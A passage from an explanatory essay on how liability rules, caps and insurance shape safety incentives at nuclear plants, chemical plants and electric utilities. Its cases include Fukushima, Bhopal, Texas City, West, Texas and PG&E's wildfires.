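|---|---|---|
| United States | $165.9 million per reactor owned, plus the insured amount | $500 million per site |
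| France | €700 million | €700 million |
| Germany (its last reactors closed in 2023) | None | €2.5 billion |
| Japan | None | ¥120 billion per site |

Even with unlimited liability, a company can lose only what it has. Germany partly addressed this by requiring €2.5 billion of financial assurance, most of which the operators' parent companies pledged jointly. But a parent might still separate itself from its reactors to avoid liability. In 2014 E.ON, then Germany's largest utility, announced that it would move its reactors into a new company along with its coal and gas plants. The government responded with a bill to keep former parents liable for dismantling reactors and storing waste, and E.ON kept the reactors.

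### What the cap is worth

A liability cap is a subsidy, because without it operators would have to buy more insurance or bear more risk. Estimates of the subsidy's value differ enormously.

| Estimate | Subsidy per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, under the $560 million cap before 1982 | $60 million |
| Dubin and Rothwell, under the $7 billion cap after 1988 | $22 million |
| The $22 million figure with Heyes and Liston-Heyes's correction | $2.2 million to $5.5 million |
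| Congressional Budget Office, under a cap of about $10 billion | $0.6 million |

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the expected damage above the cap. They fitted a curve through the NRC's estimate of the probability of a worst-case accident and the premiums insurers charged for the first $160 million of cover, which give a rough idea of how likely insurers thought smaller accidents were. Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment on the paper, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

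Correcting the contracts doesn't make the method reliable, since almost all of the subsidy comes from accidents that have never happened. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident costing the public more than $100 million, and no accident can cost more than $500 billion. If the chance of exceeding a given loss falls 100-fold each time the loss grows 100-fold, the expected harm above a $10 billion cap is about $390,000 a year. If the chance falls only 10-fold, the expected harm is about $12 million a year. Nobody has the data to choose between these assumptions.

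Insurers don't have the data either. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) noted in *Preparing for the Improbable* that insurers' premiums in the 1980s implied that a serious accident was at least 30 times as likely as the NRC estimated, even if 60 percent of the premium went on administration. In *Determining the Price of Price-Anderson*, Heyes (2002) rejected both sets of estimates derived from premiums, including his own, because the method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds, and he was sure that no one there does.

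The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* based its estimate of $600,000 a year on engineering studies instead of premiums. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant. But the accident it describes would cause $500 billion of damage and happen about three times in 100 million years. This averages only $15,000 a year, so the published explanation seems incomplete.

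These figures also limit how much the cap could reduce operators' care. The subsidy equals the expected harm the industry escapes paying for, so preventing all of that harm can't be worth more than the subsidy. If the subsidy is $600,000 a year for each reactor, the cap discourages few worthwhile precautions, but if it is $22 million, the cap could discourage many.

### What the owner of a damaged reactor loses

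Suppose a company owns a single reactor worth $5 billion, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a meltdown that would do $100 billion of harm to the public. A precaution that halves this chance saves the public $5 million a year on average. The company's share of the compensation is at most $165.9 million, so the precaution saves it only about $8,300 a year in liability. But a meltdown would also destroy the reactor, and halving the chance of that loss is worth $250,000 a year to the company.

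The risk of losing the plant therefore gives the owner about 30 times as much reason to take care as the liability does, though the two together are worth only about a twentieth of what the public would gain from that care. Abolishing the cap wouldn't help in this case, because the company's only asset is the reactor, which the accident would destroy before any victim could claim it. Unlimited liability would matter much more to a company with 20 reactors, because the other 19 could still be used to pay for the damage.

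The losses from Three Mile Island followed the same pattern. The public received $71 million, while the clean-up of the damaged reactor cost about $1 billion. State regulators also stopped the owner, General Public Utilities, from charging customers for its investment in the plant. The undamaged reactor next door did not restart until October 1985.

Charging owners the same amount per reactor after an accident weakens the incentive further. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required better control-room displays and emergency procedures but set no common deadline. Dubin and Rothwell (1987) modeled how long a profit-seeking utility would wait before making these changes. If it owed $5 million per reactor after an accident, it would wait 3.8 years. Raising the payment to $65 million shortened the wait only to 3.6 years. But if the utility could cut the $65 million by 30 percent by making its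 plant safer, it would wait only 1.65 years. These results come from a model, not a record of what utilities did, but the logic is sound. An owner who pays the same share wherever the accident happens gains little from making its own reactor safer. In the 1980s, Congress considered letting the payments vary with risk, but they are still equal.

### Did private owners run reactors less safely?

No study compares reactors with and without a cap, because every commercial reactor in the United States has one. There is better evidence on how owners respond when breakdowns cost them more. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. A regulated utility could pass most of its costs on to customers, but the new owners sold power at market prices and lost the profit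 whenever a reactor stopped.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used difference-in-differences to compare reactors that utilities sold with reactors that didn't change hands. Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious rule violations and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, even though the sold reactors also produced considerably more electricity. Critics had feared that the new owners would cut corners. Hausman's explanation for the improvement is that good maintenance prevents both accidents and lost sales.

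The improvement is uncertain. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as problems in the data on emergency shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman's *Comment* (2019) responded to their criticisms. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results contain no evidence that profit-seeking owners made reactors more dangerous.

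Lost sales can also discourage safety, because inspections require a shutdown too. In late 2001 the NRC wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. Its owner, FirstEnergy, asked to wait for a planned refueling shutdown, and the NRC agreed to a delay of several weeks. When workers examined the reactor, they found acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of its pressure vessel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick. FirstEnergy later admitted that employees had misled the NRC, and paid $28 million. The plant was closed for two years, so the delay was a bad decision even for shareholders.

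Hausman warns that the good results depend on a regulator that can close unsafe plants, and that an owner about to retire a reactor may skip repairs. The results also cover only smaller events that may be correlated with the risk of a catastrophe, not that risk itself.

Regulation provides much of the pressure to operate safely that liability would otherwise have to provide, and it is changing. A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to overhaul its rules. The NRC has since proposed to reduce reporting of events short of an emergency, relax control-room staffing and change its earthquake requirements (Martucci, 2026, *A ‘wholesale revision’ of US nuclear rules is on the table*). It has also proposed dropping the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" (Frazin, 2026, *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*). Supporters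 argue that fixed dose limits are clearer and that the old rule made plants needlessly expensive. *Nuclear Power* (2026), from the free-market think tank AIER, makes a similar complaint about federal standards and partly blames the liability cap for giving the NRC the power to set them. AIER would replace federal rulebooks with private insurance and market incentives. Under the current plan, owners would face less regulation but no more liability, because the cap stays in place until 2065.

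### Why operators police one another

Nine months after Three Mile Island, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Every American operator belongs. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades aren't public, but the chief executives see them at a meeting and learn whose plants were graded lowest.

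Companies don't usually help their rivals improve, but nuclear operators do because a serious accident at any plant could ruin them all, as Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other*, his 1994 book on INPO. Suppose each of the country's 94 working reactors is worth $5 billion, and a meltdown at one cut the value of the others by a fifth. The owner of the damaged reactor would lose a little over $5 billion. The other owners would together lose $93 billion and owe more than $15 billion in compensation, so they would have about 20 times as much at stake in that reactor's safety as its owner.

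Most of this pressure comes from the fear of losing business, and much less comes from the shared payments. The fear is realistic. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany immediately closed eight reactors, and by May 2012 every reactor in Japan was idle.

INPO has sometimes forced changes in a company's leadership. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticized the plant for years. After the shutdown it told the board of the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that the company's management culture had to change, and the chairman and the president soon left. In Rees's account, INPO's influence depended on the NRC, because a utility that ignored its peers knew the regulator could close its plant. The operators' mutual insurer also requires members to belong to INPO.

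Around 1980, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year. By 2010, most went a year without an automatic shutdown. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) also found a lower risk of unplanned outages after Three Mile Island. These improvements can't all be attributed to INPO, because the NRC tightened its rules at the same time and state regulators became less willing to let utilities charge customers for their mistakes. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* (Cooper, 2012) is more skeptical and counts the failure of voluntary self-regulation among the problems that accidents have exposed.

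Japanese operators had as much reason as American ones to fear one another's accidents. They set up their own version of the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2005, after Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) admitted falsifying inspection records. The Japanese body had far less influence over its members than INPO did.

### Fukushima: unlimited liability and a postponed sea wall

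On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power to TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant in northeast Japan. A tsunami about 14 meters high then flooded the basements that held most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. More than 150,000 people left their homes.

TEPCO was strictly liable without limit. The law made an exception for exceptionally grave natural disasters, but the government refused to apply it. In 2002 a government panel warned that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off Japan's northeast coast. It put the probability within 30 years at about 20 percent for the whole trench and 6 percent for any particular stretch. In March 2008 a TEPCO subsidiary used this forecast to estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 meters at Fukushima Daiichi. The plant had defenses against waves of about 6 meters, and its main buildings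 stood 10 meters above the sea.

That summer, engineers took the 15.7-meter estimate to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division. Muto told them to have a civil engineering society study the method first. TEPCO had built no new defenses when it reported the estimate to the regulator on March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami.

In *Why Power Companies Build Nuclear Reactors on Fault Lines* (2012), Harvard law professor J. Mark Ramseyer blamed shareholders' limited liability, applying the judgment-proof problem to TEPCO. The figures give this some support. TEPCO's shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion before the accident, and by 2023 the government put the total cost at ¥23.4 trillion. Shareholders therefore stood to lose only about 15 percent of that cost, even though the law set no limit on TEPCO's liability.

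But ¥3.4 trillion was a great deal to lose. If TEPCO had believed the 6 percent figure, and thought that half of such earthquakes would wreck the plant, its shareholders' expected loss over 30 years would have been about ¥100 billion, more than the tens of billions a sea wall would have cost. Watertight doors and generators on higher ground would have cost much less than a wall. Ramseyer's argument is therefore better at explaining why a company might build reactors on a dangerous coast than why TEPCO put off cheap defenses once it had the estimate.

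Other Japanese operators under the same law were more careful. Tohoku Electric built its Onagawa plant almost 15 meters above the sea, and the plant survived a tsunami about as high as the one at Fukushima. Japan Atomic Power used the 2002 forecast to plan flood protection at its Tokai plant. Both companies were smaller than TEPCO, so limited liability should have made them less careful.

TEPCO may have feared a shutdown more than a tsunami. An earthquake in 2007 had closed its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and pushed the company into its first annual loss in 28 years. Investigators appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that TEPCO resisted new findings about earthquakes and tsunamis because they could interrupt operations or help residents who were suing to close its plants. Admitting the danger would mean an immediate and certain loss, while the tsunami might never come. The regulator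 did little to change these incentives, since it belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

### Who paid for Fukushima

TEPCO could not have paid the claims alone. In 2011 the government set up a fund that advances it the money without interest, and in 2012 the government put in ¥1 trillion and took control of the company. Japan's other nuclear operators contribute to the fund each year, so Japan adopted a shared payment like the American one, but only after the accident. TEPCO's shares lost about 90 percent of their value, but its bondholders received everything they were owed. Lenders who expect a rescue have little reason to check whether a utility is prepared for a tsunami, and Trout lists expected bailouts among the distortions that reduce care.

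Residents sued the state as well as TEPCO, but in June 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable. Lawsuits against TEPCO have continued. In August 2026 the company apologized to 176 evacuees and settled with them for an undisclosed sum, according to The Japan Times' *Evacuees from Fukushima nuclear meltdown reach settlement with Tepco* (2026).

TEPCO shareholders also sued former executives on the company's behalf in 2012, and in July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them, including Muto, to pay TEPCO ¥13.3 trillion. The court found that they had ignored a credible warning and that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the disaster. The executives could not have paid even a thousandth of that sum, so they were far more judgment-proof than the company. In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling. It held that the executives could not have been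 expected to foresee the tsunami and stop the plant, because the 2002 forecast was not reliable enough. The shareholders appealed. In a separate criminal case, the Supreme Court had upheld the acquittals of Muto and another former executive in March 2025.

Under the High Court's reasoning, managers are safer in court if the science is still under review, which gives them some reason to keep a warning tentative. Earthquake data remain a problem in the industry. In September 2026, two top executives of a Japanese nuclear operator resigned in a scandal over data tampering (Hindustan Times, *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign*, 2026). The company faced unlimited liability, like every nuclear operator in Japan.

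## Did Bhopal and later explosions make chemical plants safer?

The deadliest industrial accident on record happened at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India. On the night of December 2, 1984, about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a highly toxic chemical, escaped and drifted over the slums next to the plant. At least 2,000 people died almost at once. The official death toll had passed 3,300 by 1989, though activists put the number far higher. The gas injured hundreds of thousands more.

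Chemical companies changed after Bhopal, but legal liability probably explains only a small part of the change. Union Carbide, the American company behind the plant, paid about a sixth of what the Indian government had sought, and shareholders who kept their shares had recovered their losses about a year after the accident. Two later explosions in Texas are also useful evidence, because one company could easily pay for the damage and the other couldn't pay for even 1 percent of it.

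### A plant that was up for sale

Union Carbide, the American parent, owned 51 percent of Union Carbide India Limited, which ran the Bhopal plant. About 24,000 other shareholders owned the rest. Indian law restricted foreign ownership, and the subsidiary dated from 1934, so Union Carbide had not set it up to avoid liability for a dangerous plant.

By 1984 the plant was losing money. Its sales had fallen to $17 million a year and it was running at less than a third of capacity, according to *A Calamity for Union Carbide* (Alexander). The two companies planned to sell all or most of it. *Bhopal Plant Disaster* (Peterson, 2008) describes how trained staff left for better jobs and managers cut each shift in the MIC unit from 15 people to 7.

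Water entered a storage tank that night and set off a violent reaction. In the usual account, workers were washing out pipes and had not inserted the metal barrier that would have kept water away from the tank. Union Carbide blamed a disgruntled worker, whom it did not name. But four safety systems should have contained the gas however the water got in, and all four failed:

- Managers had turned off the refrigeration that kept the tank cool.
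- The scrubber, which should have neutralized escaping gas, did not work.
- The flare, which should have burned the gas, was disconnected while it waited for a new pipe.
- The water jets could not reach the top of the stack where the gas was coming out.

As Shrivastava points out in *Long-term recovery from the Bhopal crisis*, sabotage would not explain these failures.

The parent company had some warning. In 1982 its own safety experts visited Bhopal and reported "serious potential for sizeable releases of toxic materials". *Paying for Bhopal* (Mokhiber, 1985), a hostile account in a magazine critical of multinationals, cites union activists who said that the plant never acted on the experts' recommendations. It also cites a former head of the Indian company, who swore that the parent had insisted on large storage tanks against local advice. But Peterson reports that in 1981 Union Carbide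 suggested importing MIC instead of making it in Bhopal, and the Indian government refused.

Managers have little reason to repair a refrigeration unit at a plant that is losing money and will soon have a new owner. The parent company had much more to lose, with assets of about $10 billion compared with roughly $100 million for the Indian subsidiary. How much of the $10 billion was at risk depended on whether a court would make the parent pay, and on which country's court heard the case.

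### Why the claims went to India

American lawyers flew to Bhopal within days to sign up clients. Krishnan (2020), in *Bhopal in the Federal Courts*, counts 145 cases in American courts, which all went to John Keenan, a federal judge in New York. India passed a law making its government the victims' sole legal representative, and the government sued in New York too. American juries award far more than Indian courts do, and India argued that its own courts could not handle a case of this size.

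Union Carbide asked Judge Keenan of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York to dismiss the cases under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court turn away a case that another country's courts are better placed to hear. The plant was in India, as were most of the witnesses and documents. In May 1986 Keenan dismissed the cases on the condition that Union Carbide accept the Indian courts' authority. He held that those courts were far better placed to decide who was at fault and how much victims should receive.

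The case then moved up through the Indian courts for almost three years. No court ruled on whether the parent was liable for its subsidiary's plant. In February 1989 the Supreme Court of India interrupted a hearing to order a settlement of $470 million, which both sides accepted immediately. The parent paid $425 million and the subsidiary $45 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India's bitter four-year fight with Union Carbide* (1989).

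Victims' groups challenged the deal. In 1991 the court kept the amount but withdrew the deal's immunity from prosecution for the company, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Court Affirms Bhopal Deal but Lifts U.S. Firm's Immunity*. Payments to individuals began only in 1993, when families received about $3,200 for each death. In 2010 an Indian court sentenced seven former managers of the subsidiary to two years in prison. The government later asked the Supreme Court to order more money from Union Carbide and its new owner, Dow Chemical, and the court refused in 2023.

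### What Bhopal cost Union Carbide

Union Carbide had roughly 70 million shares, which traded at $49 before the accident, according to Time's *A Calamity for Union Carbide*. That made the company worth about $3.4 billion.

| Compared with | Amount | The $470 million settlement as a share |
|---|---|---|
| What the Indian government had sought | $3 billion | 16% |
| Union Carbide's market value before the accident | $3.4 billion | 14% |
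| Union Carbide's sales in 1984 | $9.5 billion | 5% |
| Union Carbide's total assets | $10 billion | 5% |
| The Indian subsidiary's assets | $0.1 billion | 470% |

The parent's liability mattered so much to victims because the subsidiary could not have paid even a quarter of the settlement (last row).

Insurance reduced the cost further. An analyst quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide to Pay India Gas Victims $470 Million* said the company had $250 million in insurance cover and had already set aside $200 million. On those figures, the parent's shareholders paid about $175 million, or 5 percent of what the company had been worth. Union Carbide's shares rose about 7 percent on news of the settlement. The charge for Bhopal reduced its 1988 profit by about 8 percent, but the company still described that year as the best in its history.

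Investors had expected much worse. In the months after the accident, the shares fell from $49 to between $32 and $40, a loss of $600 million to $1.2 billion in market value. But Marcus, Bromiley and Goodman (1987), in *Preventing Corporate Crises*, found that the price began to recover within 90 trading days, largely because the company had become a cheap takeover target. GAF, a smaller chemical company, made a hostile bid in 1985. To defeat it, Union Carbide bought back more than half of its shares at $85 each and sold its best business, which made Eveready batteries and Glad bags. A shareholder who had held on through the disaster could sell a $49 share for $85 about a year later, a good return even though share prices in general had risen by more than a quarter in that time.

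Union Carbide itself did badly, taking on billions of dollars of debt and shrinking to less than half its former size by 1992. The Christian Science Monitor's *Outlook for Bhopal settlement gives Carbide sounder footing* reported that analysts in 1986 thought the takeover fight would do the company more lasting damage than Bhopal. But Bhopal helped to bring on the takeover bid, so their effects are hard to separate. Managers who saw this had good reason to fear a disaster, even if diversified shareholders did not.

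Suppose another company owned a similar plant abroad with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a similar leak. Based on the $470 million settlement, its expected damages would be $470,000 a year. Based on the $3 billion India had sought, they would be $3 million. A precaution that removed the danger for $1 million a year would therefore save the company money only if it expected to pay the larger amount. For plants in the United States, damages could be much higher than the Bhopal settlement. If an American court had awarded $500,000 for each of the deaths in the 1989 count, the total would have been about $1.7 billion before any survivor received anything.

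### How investors react to chemical disasters

Bhopal is one case, and an unusual one because of the takeover bid. *How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examines 64 explosions at chemical plants and refineries around the world between 1990 and 2005. On average, the company's shares lost 1.3 percent over two days. The loss was greater by about $164 million for each casualty and $1 billion if the accident released toxic chemicals.

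These figures measure what investors think an accident will cost the owners, including wrecked equipment, lost sales, stricter regulation and damages, minus insurance payouts. No court awards anything like $164 million for an ordinary death, so most of that amount must reflect other losses. For example, an explosion that kills more people usually also destroys more of the plant and makes a long shutdown more likely. The figures also leave out victims' uncompensated harm, so a small fall in the share price may mean either that an accident did little harm or that someone other than the owners will bear it.

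Carpentier and Suret (2015), in *Stock market and deterrence effect*, followed companies for a year after 161 major accidents that had made the front page of the New York Times. For environmental accidents, the average loss after a year was no longer distinguishable from zero, and they conclude that the stock market probably deters companies only weakly. The early losses may still have been justified, because a lasting loss of 1.3 percent would be too small to detect. A company's shares can easily move 30 percent relative to the market in a year for unrelated reasons, so even an average over 100 accidents has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. Carpentier and Suret also note that large companies can lose enormous sums after a severe accident, as BP did in 2010. Their result is a good reason to doubt that a typical accident ruins shareholders, but managers can learn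 little from it about the worst accidents.

### What the industry changed

The most direct response to Bhopal was to store less methyl isocyanate (MIC). DuPont redesigned a plant in Texas so that it made MIC and used it up immediately. Union Carbide stopped making MIC-based pesticides for five months at its sister plant in Institute, West Virginia, and spent about $5 million on safety there. In August 1985, soon after production restarted, a leak of another chemical at the plant sent more than 100 people to hospital. The plant went on storing MIC in bulk under a series of owners. In 2008 an explosion near one of its MIC tanks killed two workers. Bayer CropScience, the owner at the time, gave up MIC in 2011, about 25 years after an alternative to bulk storage became available.

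The industry responded collectively with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental code that its main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted in 1989. The share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry had fallen from 30 to 14 percent in ten years, and the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Nuclear operators had faced the same problem, and their institute sent inspectors, but chemical companies assessed their own compliance. Responsible Care had ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices but no targets for emissions or accidents. By 2000, the association had never expelled a member for ignoring the code.

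King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members became cleaner. They used emissions reports from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant with others of the same size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. In one statistical model, members then improved more slowly than non-members. In a second model, membership made no clear difference, but that model relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so its result is weak evidence either way. The whole industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over these years, so a company's progress after joining doesn't show that membership helped.

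Companies choose whether to join, which makes the program's effect hard to measure. A company with old, dirty plants may join because it needs help, and it would then look worse than others even if the program worked. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by looking at a company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up in New Jersey, joining costs it less. When it joins, its Louisiana plant becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Comparing plants like the Louisiana one with similar non-members should isolate the program's effect. Across 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly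 four years of progress.

The size of that estimate is doubtful. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version with a smaller sample, found no average effect on pollution per worker, and only some of its tests showed an increase, of 7 to 9 percent. The method also fails if a company that learns to cut pollution in New Jersey uses the same technique in Louisiana. But neither team found any sign that Responsible Care reduced pollution.

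Accidents may be different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar data to study accidents that killed at least one worker or put three in hospital. They estimated that membership cut these accidents by 69 percent. This is surprising because members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The estimate depends on members' plants being much more dangerous to begin with. Slides for the study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that the model's predicted rate for members without the program was 4.3 accidents per 100 plants, almost four times the non-members' rate. The result also only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. A simpler method, which matches members to non-members with similar recorded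 characteristics, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30 percent. That is more believable, although matching can't account for unrecorded differences.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why a voluntary program might prevent accidents but not pollution. An accident costs the company money through damages, insurance premiums and lost equipment, and managers can prevent many accidents just by paying attention. Cutting emissions often requires new equipment, and doing so brought companies little benefit because much of the pollution was legal. If they are right, Responsible Care worked where companies already had a financial reason to act.

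Critics had long wanted outside inspectors. Andrew King argues in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that successful programs often use third parties to check members. Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* studied 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010 but found no significant effect of certification on members' accidents.

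### Texas City: a company that could pay

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a distillation tower while restarting it. Flammable liquid shot out of an old vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All of the dead were contractors' employees, and most were in or near temporary trailers that BP had placed close to the unit. A flare would have burned the escaping fuel safely, but BP and the previous owner, Amoco, had passed up several chances to install one.

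The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules or fines, blamed "cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressures" from BP's senior executives (quoted in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran). After merging with Amoco, BP had told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25 percent.

BP set aside about $1.6 billion for victims' claims. At that price, even a $10 million flare was worth buying if it lowered the chance of such an accident by more than 1 in 160 over the flare's life. BP could pay the whole bill out of about one month's profit, so limited assets can't explain why it didn't buy the flare. The bill didn't lead to prompt repairs either. In 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, proposed a record $87 million in fines, mostly for hazards that BP had promised to fix after the explosion but hadn't. BP's Macondo well blew out six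 months later.

### West, Texas: a company that could not

The West Fertilizer Company sold fertilizer to farmers from a wooden building in West, a Texas town of about 2,800 people. On April 17, 2013, the building caught fire and about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate exploded. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them firefighters and other emergency responders. It injured more than 260 and wrecked a nursing home, an apartment block and several schools. The Chemical Safety Board put the losses at around $230 million.

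The company had $1 million of liability insurance, less than half a percent of the damage. An earlier insurer had dropped the company for failing to correct hazards, and another had taken it on. Texas had required oil drillers to post bonds since 2002 but did not require a fertilizer store to carry any liability insurance. The victims sued the manufacturers of the ammonium nitrate, and the manufacturers settled.

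This case closely fits the judgment-proof problem. Federal investigators concluded in 2016 that someone had set the fire deliberately, though others dispute this. Concrete bins and sprinklers might have stopped any fire from causing an explosion. Like the lifeboats in the earlier example, they would mainly have protected other people, so the owner had little reason to pay for them. The company already had unlimited liability, and it made no difference. Compulsory insurance might have made a difference if the insurer had required the bins.

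### The rules since Bhopal, and what accident counts can show

Most of the legal change after Bhopal was regulation. A 1986 law made companies tell the public which dangerous chemicals they held, and it created the Toxics Release Inventory. In 1990 Congress ordered OSHA to write accident-prevention rules to protect workers, and the EPA to write rules to protect people living nearby. OSHA issued its rules in 1992 and the EPA followed in 1996. The EPA's rules require about 12,000 sites to work out their worst possible accident and plan to prevent it.

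The EPA's rules have changed with each president since West. In January 2017, the Obama administration required companies to get outside audits after accidents and to consider safer technology. The first Trump administration removed most of these requirements in 2019, and the Biden administration restored and extended them in 2024, giving companies until 2027 to comply with most of them. In March 2025 the EPA announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and in early 2026 it proposed dropping or narrowing many of the additions. Companies deciding whether to spend money on safer technology have therefore seen federal policy change four times in ten years. Ammonium nitrate, the chemical that destroyed much of West, has never been on the EPA's list. The second Trump administration also proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board.

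Sites under the EPA's rules reported about 150 harmful accidents a year between 2004 and 2013, and about 100 a year between 2016 and 2020. Liability may have contributed to the fall, but the figures can't show how much, because the federal rules applied in every state at once and overlapped with Responsible Care, better equipment and the closure of old plants.

Accident counts also come mainly from cases where liability is weakest, because most people hurt in chemical accidents are the company's own workers, who generally can't sue it. Contractors' employees, like those who died at Texas City, often can sue the plant's owner, and some states make this easier than others. Comparing injuries to contractors' employees across those states, before and after a change in the law, would be a fairer test of whether liability makes plants safer. However, it would still only test the effect of liability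 for accidents that a large company can afford.

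## What do electric utilities do when one wildfire can bankrupt them?

In January 2019 Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), the biggest utility in California, filed for bankruptcy because it faced about $30 billion in claims from fires its power lines had started.

Utilities have since done more to prevent fires than most of the companies described so far did to prevent their own disasters. California's three big private utilities now spend about $9 billion a year on prevention, and PG&E's lines start far fewer fires than they otherwise would. But most utilities acted only after a fire of their own, customers paid for most of the work, and the companies have asked lawmakers to limit what they owe for fires.

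### Liability without fault

California's constitution requires the government to compensate people whose property it takes or damages for public use. Owners can sue for that compensation under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, without having to prove fault. California courts extended the doctrine to private utilities (Legal Planet, *$75k and a Dead Bird*, 2026). They did so partly because utilities are monopolies protected by the state, according to Cal Advocates (2023), the state's advocate for utility customers. A utility therefore owes for property damage from any fire its equipment starts, even if it followed every safety rule. Victims still have to prove fault to recover for deaths and injuries.

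The courts also assumed that a utility could spread the cost among its customers, as a city can through taxes. But a private utility needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to raise its prices, and the CPUC lets it pass on these costs only if it acted reasonably. Lines owned by San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) started several fires in 2007, and in 2017 the CPUC refused to let the company charge customers for the last $379 million of the resulting costs. SDG&E's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2019) argued that strict liability was unconstitutional unless the state made sure that customers shared the cost, but the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

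Shareholders pay for a fire only if the California Public Utilities Commission decides, often years later, that the utility was careless. Wharton (2018) concluded that California's rules gave utilities poor incentives, and recommended that the state define the right precautions before a fire instead of judging them afterwards.

### PG&E's bankruptcy

In October 2017, fires burned across the wine country north of San Francisco, and investigators traced most of the large ones to PG&E's equipment. On November 8, 2018, a worn, almost century-old hook on a PG&E transmission tower broke and dropped a live cable. The resulting Camp Fire destroyed the town of Paradise and killed 85 people. PG&E had considered turning off power in the area that day because of high winds, but its shutoff plan did not cover high-voltage lines like the one that failed.

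PG&E's shares were worth about $35 billion before the 2017 fires, slightly more than the claims it later faced. By January 2019 they had fallen by about 90 percent. With that much for shareholders to lose, limited assets don't explain why nobody replaced the hook, just as they don't explain BP's decisions at Macondo.

PG&E settled for $25.5 billion, of which $13.5 billion went to a trust for victims, $11 billion to insurers and investors who had bought insurers' claims, and $1 billion to local governments. Half of the victims' money came as PG&E stock, which could lose value if the company started another fire. The trust has paid roughly 70 percent of the value of approved claims. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and left bankruptcy in July 2020.

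Customers also paid part of the costs. A 2018 law let utilities charge customers for the 2017 fires, even where the utility had been careless, once the costs exceeded what the company could afford. PG&E accepted that the CPUC should treat all its 2017 fire costs as unreasonable, and in 2021 it won approval for $7.5 billion of bonds that customers repay through their bills. According to the California Assembly's analysis of a later bill, *SB 254* (2025), shareholders would have paid these costs under the old rules. PG&E promised customers credits to offset the charge. The law covered only past fires, so it could not have made PG&E careless in 2017, but it gave utilities a reason to expect help after the next disaster.

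### What PG&E did next

SDG&E could already prevent fires on windy days by turning the power off. *Wildfires and Powerline Ignitions* (Gershunov 2025) traces these shutoffs to the lawsuits over the 2007 Witch Fire. PG&E did not use one until October 2018. A year later it cut power to more than 900,000 homes and businesses at once.

PG&E also cleared more trees and began burying lines. In July 2021, weeks after a tree hit one of its lines and started the Dixie Fire, the company began testing "fast-trip" settings, which make circuit breakers more sensitive on dangerous days. If a branch touches a line, the breaker cuts the power almost immediately, usually before anything catches fire. By 2022 PG&E was using these settings on all 25,000 miles of local lines in high-risk areas.

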